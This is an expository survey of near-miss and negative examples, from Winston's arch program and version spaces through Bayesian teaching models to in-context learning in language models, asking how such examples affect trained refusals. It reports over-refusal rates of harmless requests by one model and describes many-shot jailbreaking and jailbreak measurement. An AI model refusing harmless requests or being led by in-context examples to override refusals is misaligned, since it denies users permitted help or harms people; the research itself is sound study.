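# Near-miss and negative examples in context, and their effect on trained refusals

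## What are near misses, in-context learning and trained refusals?

A near miss is an example that falls outside a category but differs from its members in only one or very few respects. Patrick Winston introduced the idea in his 1970 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. His computer program learned simple concepts, such as the arch, from arrangements of toy blocks.

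*Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes how a teacher used four scenes to teach a program what an arch is. The first scene showed two upright blocks with a third lying across them. The program stored the scene as a network of objects and relations, such as one block supporting another, under the name "arch". In the second scene, the uprights touched but little else had changed, so the program tentatively identified it as an arch too. The teacher told it that this was wrong, and the program recorded that the uprights of an arch must not touch. The third scene lacked the support relations and was not an arch either, so the program marked support as required. The fourth scene was an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick. The program searched its memory for the smallest class that included both shapes, which was "prism", and broadened its description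 to match. After the four scenes, the program's description of an arch was a prism resting on two upright blocks with a gap between them.

More arches would not have taught the program about the gap. An arch with a gap fits the rule that the uprights must stand apart, and it fits the looser rule that they may stand apart just as well. Seifter, in *Mega-Recitation 7*, an MIT class on Winston's method, sorts the program's operations into two groups. Positive examples only ever loosen the description, by widening a range, moving up to a broader class or dropping a condition. Only a near miss can tighten it, by requiring a feature or forbidding one. A thousand arches would therefore have left the program as ready as before to accept the touching blocks. (A statistical learner could treat a long run of gaps as evidence in itself, which is a matter for formal concept learning.)

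The method depends on a rejected example differing from the current description in just one way. Seifter explains that if there are two differences, either could be the reason for the rejection, and the program changes nothing. The program also learns nothing from a rejected example that its description already excludes. In a lesson on table lamps that Seifter's class worked through, the description came to limit height to between 11 and 24 inches, so a 60-inch lamp marked as a non-example taught the program nothing. The order of examples also matters, because the program keeps no record of past ones. Minsky and Papert warned that a bad order could put the program, or a child, "irreparably off the track". Near misses therefore teach quickly, but they require a teacher who knows the concept and has a fair idea of what the learner currently believes.

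### Learning from the prompt

Winston's program rewrote a stored description after each scene, but a large language model can pick up a pattern from examples with no lasting change to itself. Developers first pretrain such a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, studied what a pretrained model does with a few worked examples in its prompt. The model continues the pattern without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Each worked example is called a shot.

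Suppose that a prompt consists of these four lines:

- half past four in the afternoon: 16:30
- quarter to nine in the morning: 08:45
- ten past eleven at night: 23:10
- twenty to seven in the evening:

A capable model will complete the last line with 18:40. The prompt contains no instruction, so only the three shots show that the answer uses the 24-hour clock. Like Winston's arches, the shots leave some ambiguity, since they don't show whether 8:45 would be acceptable in place of 08:45. Another line that gave 8:45 and marked it as wrong would resolve this. That line would be a near miss, because 8:45 differs from a right answer by a single zero. It is an empirical question whether a language model would use the line as Winston's program would have.

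Examples that show only right answers help. On a trivia benchmark, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many as the test allowed, typically between 10 and 100. Brown and colleagues found that larger models generally gained more from the examples. They left open whether the model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from pretraining. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, also uses "in-context learning" to cover both possibilities, but notes that practitioners often use the term as if the model were learning something new. The difference matters for refusals because, if recognition is enough, a few examples could bring back a behaviour that later training had suppressed, without teaching the model anything.

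### How a model comes to refuse

Pretraining does not reliably teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so developers train it to do so afterwards. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good replies, and for a harmful request the good reply is a refusal. Developers then train it on preference data, which contain a better and a worse reply to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a separate reward model to imitate people's preferences and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

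In a preference pair meant to teach safety, the chosen reply is a refusal and the rejected reply complies with a harmful request. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on over 100,000 preference pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. According to the report, the contrast in the safety pairs teaches the model which categories of request it should refuse. Refusals written by people inflated the model's refusal rate and made it forget other things it had learned, but refusals it had generated itself did neither.

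Preference training can also fail outright. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts at DPO on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, all made before the model was given supervised safety examples. None of them stopped it from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model refused none of 16 held-out requests even though the training measures were close to perfect. The paper attributes the failures to a small dataset working against a strong existing tendency to comply. This is only one small model, but it is a reminder that a trained refusal is added to a model's other dispositions and does not erase them.

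Whether a model refuses a request can also depend on its wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's model o3 for the same technical information about pyrotechnics. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the one that sounded malicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore shifted its focus from the apparent intent of the request to the safety of the reply. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each reply is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe reply receives no reward, however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers a safe alternative can still receive a substantial one. GPT-5 still refuses when it cannot safely fulfil any part of a request.

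Developers already use something close to near misses to place this boundary. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) took harmful requests and replaced the words that made them harmful with innocent ones, so that each new request looked harmful but deserved an answer. They trained on pairs of original and edited requests, and also used the pairs to measure over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B complied with at most 0.5% of the harmful requests in their two main test sets, but it refused 32% of the harmless counterparts in one set and 45% in the other. These refusal rates may be too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

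### Three meanings of "negative example"

Papers use the word "negative" for three quite different things, and confusing them can turn a finding upside down.

In Winston's sense, a negative example is a case labeled as outside a concept. The touching blocks are one, and so is "8:45" in a list of time formats that labels it unacceptable. Such an example shows where the concept ends, and it need not be an answer that anyone gave.

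Hamdan and Yuret use the term for replies that are incorrect, rejected or suboptimal. The equivalent in a prompt is a mistake shown so that the model can avoid it. For example, a line might turn ten past eleven at night into 11:10, with a note that this is wrong and perhaps the right answer beside it. A mistake shown this way may also be a near miss. Because the wrong text appears where a reply normally would, the prompt contains an example of the behaviour its writer wants to prevent.

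A prompt can also show a refusal as the model's reply. For example, the prompt for a railway's timetable assistant might include a customer's request for a soup recipe, followed by an apology and an explanation that the assistant only handles train times. Because nothing marks that reply as wrong, it is a positive example in concept learning terms, an instance of how the assistant should behave, even though it declines the request.

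The "negative" reply is the one that complies in a safety preference pair, but the one that declines in a prompt that demonstrates refusals. Readers therefore can't interpret a claim that negative examples made a model safer unless they know what the examples contained. It is clearest to use "negative example" only for a case shown as falling outside the wanted concept or behaviour, and to call a refusal shown as a reply a "refusal demonstration".

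### Measuring whether a refusal holds

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Its attack success rate is the share of test requests on which it works.

That rate needs a baseline, because models sometimes comply with undisguised harmful requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same requests with and without jailbreaks. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them, so the baseline was more than half of the rate under attack. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies with jailbreaks than without. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that a model may refuse a prompt because it looks like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asks for.

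The rate also depends heavily on who or what judges the replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on three models. One method had a success rate of 96.0% when the test was simply whether the reply lacked stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when another language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. Many of the replies that passed the first test did not answer the request. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, so a method with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in ninety attempts. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore rarely directly comparable.

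A finer measure is the log-probability of a reply, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. For a reply $a$ to a request $q$, it is the sum over the reply's tokens:

$$\log p(a \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $a_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The log-probability is never above zero, and it is closer to zero for more probable replies. For example, a two-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.1 and a natural log-probability of about −2.3. Log-probability can show that a refusal is becoming less probable even while the model still refuses, which a count of successful attacks would not show.

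Hamdan and Yuret tested Winston's idea on language models. They trained one version of Mistral-7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on incorrect answers, then scored each option by the difference between the log-probabilities the two versions gave it. Accuracy was 60% for the original model, 66% after training on correct answers alone and 81% with both versions combined. The most useful wrong answers were plausible ones from the same question, such as "salt water" for "Which substance is a compound?", where the right answer is "table salt". Text from an unrelated test helped less, raising accuracy to about 70%. The researchers doubt that a few hundred wrong answers could have supplied the missing science, and conclude that the model already had the knowledge and that training helped it separate right answers from plausible wrong ones. The experiment is good evidence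 that near misses can be unusually informative in training, but weaker evidence about their effect in prompts, because it changed the model's weights and the combined model could only choose among fixed options.

In many-shot jailbreaking, a prompt contains a large number of examples of compliance, which make a model more likely to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The effect of adding negative examples for contrast is less obvious. They might only make the request more precise. The model should then respond as it would to the same request stated clearly, and it might even recognise a harmful request more easily. Or they might strengthen the evidence for compliance enough to override the trained refusal, even when the request was already clear.

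## How do negative examples narrow down a concept?

Winston's program held a single description of an arch and revised it after each scene. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, proposed keeping every rule that fits the examples so far and deleting a rule as soon as an example contradicts it. The remaining rules are the version space, and the procedure, called candidate elimination, finds all of them without backtracking. Mitchell described its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy.

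A version space may be too large to list, so the program stores only its edges, which are the most specific and the most general rules that fit the examples. Every rule between the edges also fits. One rule is more general than another if it accepts everything the other accepts and more. When a positive example falls outside the most specific rule, the program widens that rule just enough to include it. When a negative example falls inside the most general rule, the program narrows that rule just enough to exclude it. Learning is complete when the two edges meet.

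Suppose that the concept is an unbroken run of whole numbers somewhere between 1 and 10, such as "3 to 8" or "5 to 5". There are 55 such intervals. A teacher has "4 to 6" in mind and gives four examples:

| Example | Most specific rule | Most general rule | Intervals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 is inside | 4 to 4 | 1 to 10 | 28 |
| 6 is inside | 4 to 6 | 1 to 10 | 20 |
| 7 is outside | 4 to 6 | 1 to 6 | 4 |
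| 3 is outside | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 1 |

The number 7 is a near miss because it lies just past the end of the interval. If the teacher had used 10 as the first negative example instead, 16 of the 20 intervals would have remained, because that would only have lowered the highest possible end point from 10 to 9.

We can measure this narrowing in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The near miss 7 gives $\log_2(20/4) = 2.32$ bits, while the distant negative 10 gives $\log_2(20/16) = 0.32$ bits. Adding more distant negatives doesn't help much. The five examples 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 together leave four intervals, the same number as the near miss 7 alone.

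Much of the near miss's value comes from the positive examples before it. If the teacher had begun with 7, that example would have left 27 of the 55 intervals and given only 1.03 bits, because the concept could still have been on either side of 7. The program would have stored two most general rules, "1 to 6" and "8 to 10", and deleted "8 to 10" on learning that 4 was inside. The order of the examples doesn't change the end result. Winston's program would have ignored an example that it could explain in two ways, but candidate elimination keeps both explanations until later examples rule one out.

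However, a single wrong label can make the method fail. If the teacher mislabels 5 as outside after giving 4 and 6 as inside, no interval fits and the version space is empty. Mislabeling 7 as inside may be worse, because the program then deletes the right answer and keeps 16 wrong ones that fit all the labels.

A near miss can be counted on to give as much as 2.32 bits only when someone who already knows the boundary chooses it. A learner that chose its own questions would have no special reason to ask about 7. Of the 20 intervals that fit the two positives, 16 include 7, so the learner would probably hear "inside" and gain 0.32 bits. Averaged over both answers, a question about 7 gives 0.72 bits, the same as a question about 10. The best question is about 2, which half of the intervals include, so either answer gives one bit.

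### What positive examples can never settle

With only 55 candidates, a learner could do without negative examples by always guessing the narrowest interval that fits. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that any strategy can fail without negative examples when there are infinitely many candidates. His work grew out of a question about how children learn to speak, since they are often thought to hear plenty of sentences but get little information about which strings of words are not sentences.

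In Gold's model a language is a set of strings, so the results also apply to other kinds of concepts. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes the two ways in which Gold's learner may receive examples. A "text" is an endless sequence that contains every member of the language and nothing else. An "informant" is an endless sequence of all possible strings, each labelled as inside or outside the language. The learner makes a guess after each example. It succeeds if it eventually reaches the right guess and never changes it, though it need not detect that it has done so. Gold called this identification in the limit.

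Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains the central result and its proof. The result concerns a class made up of an infinite series of languages, each containing all of the previous one and more, plus one language that contains everything in the series and nothing else. No learner can learn this class from texts alone.

Suppose the candidate rules are "up to 1", "up to 2", "up to 3" and so on forever, together with "all whole numbers". An unhelpful teacher repeats the number 1 until the learner guesses "up to 1", then mixes in 2 until the learner guesses "up to 2", and carries on in the same way. If the learner never reaches the right guess at some stage, it has failed to learn that stage's rule. If it reaches the right guess at every stage, it keeps changing its guess forever. But the sequence then contains every whole number, so the right answer was "all whole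 numbers", and the learner never settled on it.

Negative examples remove the problem. The learner can guess "all whole numbers" until it sees a number marked as outside the rule, and from then on guess that the rule stops just below the smallest such number. If the true rule is "up to 6", only the negative example 7 makes the guess correct, and it stays correct from then on. Gold also found that the regular languages, a fairly simple family, can't be learned from texts (positive examples only), although much richer families can be learned from informants (positive and negative examples).

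Johnson wrote partly to correct misreadings of the theorem. The difficulty comes from nesting, not from the complexity of any one language. When one candidate language contains another, a learner that has guessed too broadly will never see a positive example that proves it wrong. Any single language is trivially learnable by a learner that always guesses it, and so is an infinite class of languages, no two of which share a string. Johnson also stresses that the theorem covers every possible learner, whatever its memory or biases. For instance, a learner that prefers narrow rules would still fail on the whole numbers, because it would never arrive at "all whole numbers".

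In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out when positive examples are enough to learn a language from a given family, provided a computer can decide whether any given string belongs to any given language in the family. Each language $L$ must have a "telltale", a finite set of its members that is not contained in any proper subset of $L$ in the family. Once a learner has seen the telltale, it can guess $L$ knowing that no narrower language in the family also fits. If the learner is a computer program, there must also be a procedure that lists the telltales. The rule "up to 6" has the telltale {6}, since every rule in the family that includes 6 also includes everything below it. "All whole numbers" has no telltale, because any finite set of numbers also fits some "up to" rule.

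Each of the 55 intervals has a telltale too: its end points. A learner that guesses the narrowest interval that fits would therefore have reached "4 to 6" as soon as it had seen 4 and 6. That guess would have been right, but 19 wider intervals would also have fitted the evidence until the near misses 3 and 7 ruled them out.

### How few examples can a teacher use?

Gold and Angluin studied what a learner can work out eventually. A prompt has room for only a handful of examples, so it is more useful to know how few examples a good teacher needs to convey a concept. The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of labelled examples that rules out every other concept in the class. The teaching dimension of a class is the number its hardest concept requires.

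A teacher needs four examples to single out the interval "4 to 6", namely the end points 4 and 6 and the near misses 3 and 7. Only 7 distinguishes it from "4 to 7", and only 3 distinguishes it from "3 to 6". Only 4 rules out "5 to 6", and only 6 rules out "4 to 5". Four examples are still enough when the range is larger, and can single out any of the 500,500 intervals between 1 and 1,000.

Some concepts are far easier to teach with negative examples than with positive ones. Suppose a rule accepts either every number from 1 to 10 or every number except one. A teacher can convey "every number except 7" just by saying that 7 is outside the rule. To teach "every number", the teacher must go through all ten, because any number left out could be the exception. The same is true whenever a broad rule has a small exception, which is one reason to expect a few well-chosen negative examples to narrow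 down a concept considerably.

However, teaching dimension assumes a learner that rules out an interval only when an example contradicts it, no matter how unlikely the interval has become.

### When do positives make negatives redundant?

If someone gives 4, 6, 5, 5, 4, 6, 4, 5, 6 and 5 as examples of a rule, few people would suspect that the rule is "1 to 10", because it would be too much of a coincidence for 1 to 3 and 7 to 10 never to appear. Gold's learner can't reason this way, because it must succeed on every sequence, including misleading ones.

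Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths gave an account of such reasoning in 2001, based on Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis $h$ and a set of examples $X$,

$$p(h \mid X) \propto p(X \mid h)\,p(h)$$

The prior $p(h)$ is the weight the learner gives a hypothesis $h$ before seeing the examples $X$. The likelihood $p(X \mid h)$ is the probability of getting those examples if $h$ is true. The learner multiplies the two for each hypothesis and scales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior $p(h \mid X)$, the weight after seeing the examples. To judge whether a new item belongs to the concept, the learner adds up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that include it. Some accounts of in-context learning treat a language model as roughly this kind of learner.

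The likelihood depends on how the examples were chosen. Under what Tenenbaum and Griffiths call weak sampling, someone picks items without regard to the rule and then labels them. Every hypothesis that fits the labels then has the same likelihood, and the rest have a likelihood of zero. With equal priors, the result is a version space whose hypotheses are equally probable, so each of the 20 intervals that fit the positives 4 and 6 has a posterior of 5%.

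Under strong sampling, the positives come at random from the concept itself. If a hypothesis has $|h|$ members, each positive example has probability $1/|h|$, so $n$ independent examples that fit it have likelihood

$$p(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

Under the size principle, smaller hypotheses receive more support from the same examples, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. The rule "4 to 6" covers three numbers and "1 to 10" covers ten, so two positive examples that fit both rules favour the narrower one by a factor of about 11, and ten favour it by about 170,000.

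This considerably affects how informative a near miss is. The table below assumes equal priors for all 55 intervals and positives that lie between 4 and 6, including both 4 and 6. The last column gives the information the learner would gain by then checking 7 and finding it outside the interval.

| Positives seen | Posterior for "4 to 6" | Information from the near miss 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 1.38 bits |
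| 5 | 52% | 0.51 bits |
| 10 | 88% | 0.10 bits |
| 20 | 99% | less than 0.01 bits |

After ten positive examples, the near miss adds almost no information. Under weak sampling it would still provide 2.32 bits, however many positives the learner had seen, because further numbers between 4 and 6 would not have ruled out any hypotheses.

Positive examples make negative ones redundant only if the competing hypotheses cover noticeably different numbers of cases. For example, each random positive other than 7 favours the rule "any whole number up to a million except 7" over "any whole number up to a million", but only by a ratio of 1,000,000 to 999,999. It would take almost 700,000 positives to double the odds in favour of the rule with the exception, while a single negative example, 7, would rule out the other one. Negative examples therefore remain useful for learning small exceptions to broad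 rules, even when the learner has many positives.

A strong prior can also make negative examples redundant. If a learner is already 99% sure where a boundary lies, an example that confirms it provides less than 0.02 bits of information. An ideal learner should likewise learn almost nothing from near misses around a request that is already clear, so any large effect on refusals would need another explanation.

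### What a teacher's choice implies

The size principle reverses for negative examples. Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, consider a learner who assumes that someone set out to give a negative example and picked one at random from everything outside the concept. If there are $N$ items in all, the likelihood of that example is $1/(N-|h|)$ under any hypothesis $h$ that excludes it, where $|h|$ is the number of items in the concept. A larger concept leaves fewer items outside, so each is more likely to be picked. Such an example therefore favours the largest concept that excludes it.

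A helpful teacher wouldn't pick at random, though. Suppose the learner who knows that 4 and 6 are inside now hears that 10 is outside. If the learner only rules out the intervals that contain 10, the example provides 0.32 bits and lowers the probability that 7 is inside from 80% to 75%. But if the learner expects the teacher to mark the upper boundary with the closest number outside it, the example provides more information. The teacher would have chosen 7 if the interval had stopped at 6, so choosing 10 implies that the interval runs up to 9. That leaves only four candidates, so the example provides 2.32 bits, and the learner becomes certain that 7, 8 and 9 are inside. If the teacher in fact had "4 to 6" in mind and chose 10 carelessly, the learner will be wrong about all three numbers despite being certain.

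Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, turned this kind of reasoning into a working model. They began with a plain Bayesian learner that assumes weak sampling. They then modelled a teacher who picks a set of examples $c$ for a rule $r$ according to how well the plain learner would recover the rule from it:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(c \mid r) \propto \left[\pi(c)\,P_{\text{plain}}(r \mid c)\right]^{\alpha}$$

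Here $\pi(c)$ favours small sets of short examples, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the teacher stick more closely to the best sets. Finally, they built a second learner whose likelihood for each rule is the helpful teacher's probability of giving these examples if that rule were true.

Ouyang and Frank compared the learners on examples written by people. The learner that assumed a helpful teacher generally did better, and under some settings its accuracy was 0.8, against 0.25 for the plain learner. With $\alpha = 1$ it had no advantage. The test was also small, since the learners chose from only three candidate rules each time. Ouyang and Frank suggest that a mislabelled example could do particular damage to a learner that expects help, but they did not test this.

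### How people choose negative examples

The examples in that comparison came from an experiment on how people teach. Ouyang and Frank asked online workers to teach a friend four rules about strings of characters, and kept the results from 39 of them. One rule matched only strings of exactly five digits, and another only strings in square brackets. The workers could give as many examples as they liked and label each as matching the rule or not.

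The teachers gave between 1 and 13 examples for each rule, with roughly equal numbers of positives and negatives, and mislabelled 6.6% of them. Many of the negatives almost matched the rule. For the bracket rule, a teacher might give a string with an opening bracket but no closing one. Teachers often seemed to make a negative by lightly editing a positive, such as following 12345 with 1234 for the five-digit rule. This is close to Winston's method, though most of the teachers had no programming experience.

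The evidence for near misses is partly impressionistic because Ouyang and Frank did not measure how close the negative examples were to the boundary. They instead measured whether the examples formed groups of similar strings, counting strings as similar if they were within two single-character edits of each other. The average set contained 3.27 groups, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The first example in a group was positive in 102 cases and negative in 28. That order makes sense because a near miss is more useful to a learner who has already seen a similar positive example.

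Ouyang and Frank showed each set of examples to ten other people and asked them to guess the rule. Success varied a good deal between rules and between teachers, some of whom had given only one example. Some learners came up with rules that the teachers had probably never considered. For the five-digit rule, some thought the digits had to be in increasing order, as they are in 12345. Negative examples can't correct this kind of misreading unless the teacher has thought of it, but another positive example such as 58432, which one teacher gave, would correct it at once.

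People also seem to take a teacher's intentions into account. Ouyang and Frank describe an earlier study in which people taught the position of a rectangle by marking points inside and outside it. Learners did well with helpfully chosen points, but worse with the same points when the researchers told them the choice had been random.

### When negative evidence widens a generalisation

Kalish and Lawson (2007), in *Negative evidence and inductive generalisation*, found that preschool children, young schoolchildren and adults all generalised more readily from a positive example when they also had a negative one. In one of their problems, people were more confident that two wolves shared an invented type of ear after hearing that a lion had a different type. Many psychological models of generalisation predict the opposite because they rest on similarity, so learning that one thing lacks a property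 lowers the estimated chance that similar things have it.

Voorspoels and colleagues investigated why this happens. In their first experiment, 175 psychology students read short accounts of supposed discoveries and rated how far each one applied to other things. In one account, Mozart's music produces alpha waves in the brain. Some students saw only that fact. Others also learned that the sound of a falling rock does not produce alpha waves (a distant negative), or that Metallica's music does not (a closer one). The students then judged how likely Bach, Nirvana and a waterfall were to produce alpha waves. Each student worked through six topics, including fruit, ships and insects.

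Across the topics, the distant negative raised the average rating for the "Nirvana" type of item from 35% to 54%. The students had also typed a rule to explain what they had read, and these rules account for the increase. After the distant negative, students whose rule covered the whole category, such as "music", gave the Nirvana-type item an average of 73%, while those with a narrower rule gave it about 25%.

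The close negative did not raise ratings for items like Bach, which already averaged 72% across the conditions and may have had little room to rise. But it almost eliminated rules as broad as "music" or "all sounds". Among the remaining rules, the researchers estimated that 45% of the support for "only Mozart" had moved to broader ones such as "classical music" (plausible range 23% to 62%). The close negative therefore seems to have ruled out the broadest rules and made the broadest remaining one more attractive.

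The effect was smaller in a second experiment, which tested 79 students and used only animals. For instance, students who were told that dogs had some property became more willing to extend it to donkeys when they were also told that magpies lacked it. Ratings for such items were already 56% without the negative example, which probably explains why they rose less.

The researchers compared three explanations in a simulation with 100 sounds, including 50 pieces of music, 10 of them classical. After learning that Mozart had a property, the simulated learner gave Nirvana a probability of about 0.50 of having it too. Learning that a falling rock lacked the property reduced this to 0.43 if the learner assumed that the rock was chosen at random from all the sounds. The probability rose to 0.58 if the learner assumed that it was chosen at random from the sounds without the property, and to 0.70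 if the learner assumed that a helpful teacher chose it. A helpful teacher with only classical music in mind would have used Metallica as the negative example, so the choice of a falling rock suggests that all music has the property.

The third experiment tested this explanation on 200 online workers. One group learned that earlier participants had judged the negative example helpful. The other group turned over one of 49 face-down cards, each supposedly showing a random fact, but everyone saw the same one. The negative example widened people's generalisations in the first group by a moderate 0.41 standard deviations. In the second group the effect was 0.07, and the analysis favoured no effect by 7 to 1. The two groups also saw different filler questions, chosen to make each story believable, so the experiment can't separate what people were told about the example from the impression those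 questions gave. Either way, people drew different conclusions from the same negative fact depending on why they thought they were seeing it.

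## How does a language model infer the task from examples?

Pretraining only trains a language model to predict the next token. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that this also teaches the model to infer a task from a few examples, because predicting ordinary text requires the same kind of inference. A document usually keeps to one subject and one format, so a model that can identify the kind of document will predict the rest more accurately. When the model receives a list of examples instead, the same ability lets it identify what they have in common.

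Short biographies, for example, typically give a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although an occupation would also be a true continuation.

Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that runs through a document its concept. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts:

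$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

For each concept, the integral multiplies the probability of the output if that concept were the right one by the concept's posterior probability given the prompt. It then adds up these products. Tenenbaum and Griffiths' learner judges new items in the same way, with hypotheses in place of concepts.

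Suppose there are only two concepts, "name, then occupation" with a prior of 80% and "name, then nationality" with a prior of 20%, and that each example in the prompt is ten times as probable under the nationality concept. The odds in favour of nationality go from 1:4 to 10:4 after one example and 100:4 after two, so its posterior rises from 20% to 71% and then 96%. If "Polish" has a probability of 0.6 under the nationality concept and 0.01 under the occupation concept, the model's probability for "Polish" rises from 0.13 with no examples to 0.58 with two.

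The model doesn't need to carry out this calculation explicitly. If the training text comes from a mixture of concepts and the model has learned to continue it perfectly, its predictions will match the formula however it computes them. This is why Xie and colleagues call the inference implicit.

One difficulty is that prompts don't look like the training text. A biography does not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a list of examples is improbable under every concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's best guess still approaches the right answer as examples accumulate, provided that each example reveals more about the concept than the jumps between examples obscure. The proof compares a rival concept $\theta$ with the right one, $\theta^*$:

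$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

With $n$ examples, the evidence for a rival concept $\theta$ relative to the right one is $e^{n r_n(\theta)}$, so if $r_n(\theta)$ settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. Longer examples help because they contain more information about the concept, some of it in the inputs rather than the answers. For example, a list of famous names suggests a biography even if the nationalities beside them are wrong.

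The proof assumes that a hidden Markov model generated each document, producing tokens while moving at random between hidden states. It also assumes that the right concept occurred in pretraining. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial dataset called GINC. They defined five concepts, each a hidden Markov model with its own transition probabilities, and used them to generate 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in total. They trained small models on these documents, then prompted the models with up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. The models were transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, and LSTMs, an older type that processes text one token at a time. Both types learned from the examples in their prompts,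 and they were more accurate when the examples were longer or more numerous.

This ability disappeared when Xie and colleagues removed the hidden structure. Neither a transformer trained on a single concept nor one trained on random transitions improved with more examples, although the second had seen every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. A normally trained transformer also failed on prompts from five new concepts. The GINC models could therefore recognise concepts from their training but couldn't learn new ones from the prompt.

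The experiments also produced results that the theory doesn't cover. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, accuracy was 60% for a 4-layer transformer, 81% for 12 layers and 85% for 16, although the two larger models were equally good at predicting ordinary GINC text. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some settings a few examples were worse than none, perhaps because the unusual format of the prompt lowered accuracy until there were more examples. GPT-3 behaves in similar ways, so GINC is useful for studying these effects on a small scale. The GINC results show that implicit inference can arise from next-token prediction, but they don't establish that large language models work this way.

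### Gradient descent and copying

A rival account treats the examples in a prompt as a tiny training set. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveys research on this idea. Developers normally train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens. Dai and colleagues, and separately von Oswald and colleagues, argued that attention can have much the same effect on a prediction as gradient descent, while the weights stay fixed.

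The similarity is easiest to see for a linear rule, which multiplies the input by some weights. If the weights start at zero, one step of gradient descent on squared error gives the following prediction for a new input $x$:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The examples have inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, $\eta$ is the step size, and the product $x_i \cdot x$ is larger when the two inputs are more alike. A simplified form of attention computes the same kind of sum. It compares the current token with each earlier token and adds up the earlier tokens' contents, giving more weight to closer matches.

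Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the new input is 3 and the step size is 0.1. The first step predicts 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The next two steps predict 4.5 and 5.25. Each step halves the distance to the right answer, 6. A stack of attention layers could carry out several such steps.

According to Zhou and colleagues' survey, Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on linear functions and found that they could learn new ones from a prompt about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method. There is weaker evidence that ordinary language models learn from a prompt through something like gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues found only a weak correlation between in-context learning and gradient descent, and major differences in how information moves through the model. Shen and colleagues pointed out that much of the support came from models trained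 specifically to learn in context, or from weights set by hand. They also found that the order of the examples affects in-context learning and gradient descent differently. Even for linear functions, Fu and colleagues argue that transformers do something closer to Newton's method, which needs far fewer steps than gradient descent.

Induction heads are a more concrete mechanism. An attention head is one of several units that perform attention in parallel in a layer. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. If a text has mentioned "Baker Street", the head makes "Street" more likely the next time "Baker" appears. The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that passes information from each token to the next. "Street" then carries information about "Baker", which the induction head can search for.

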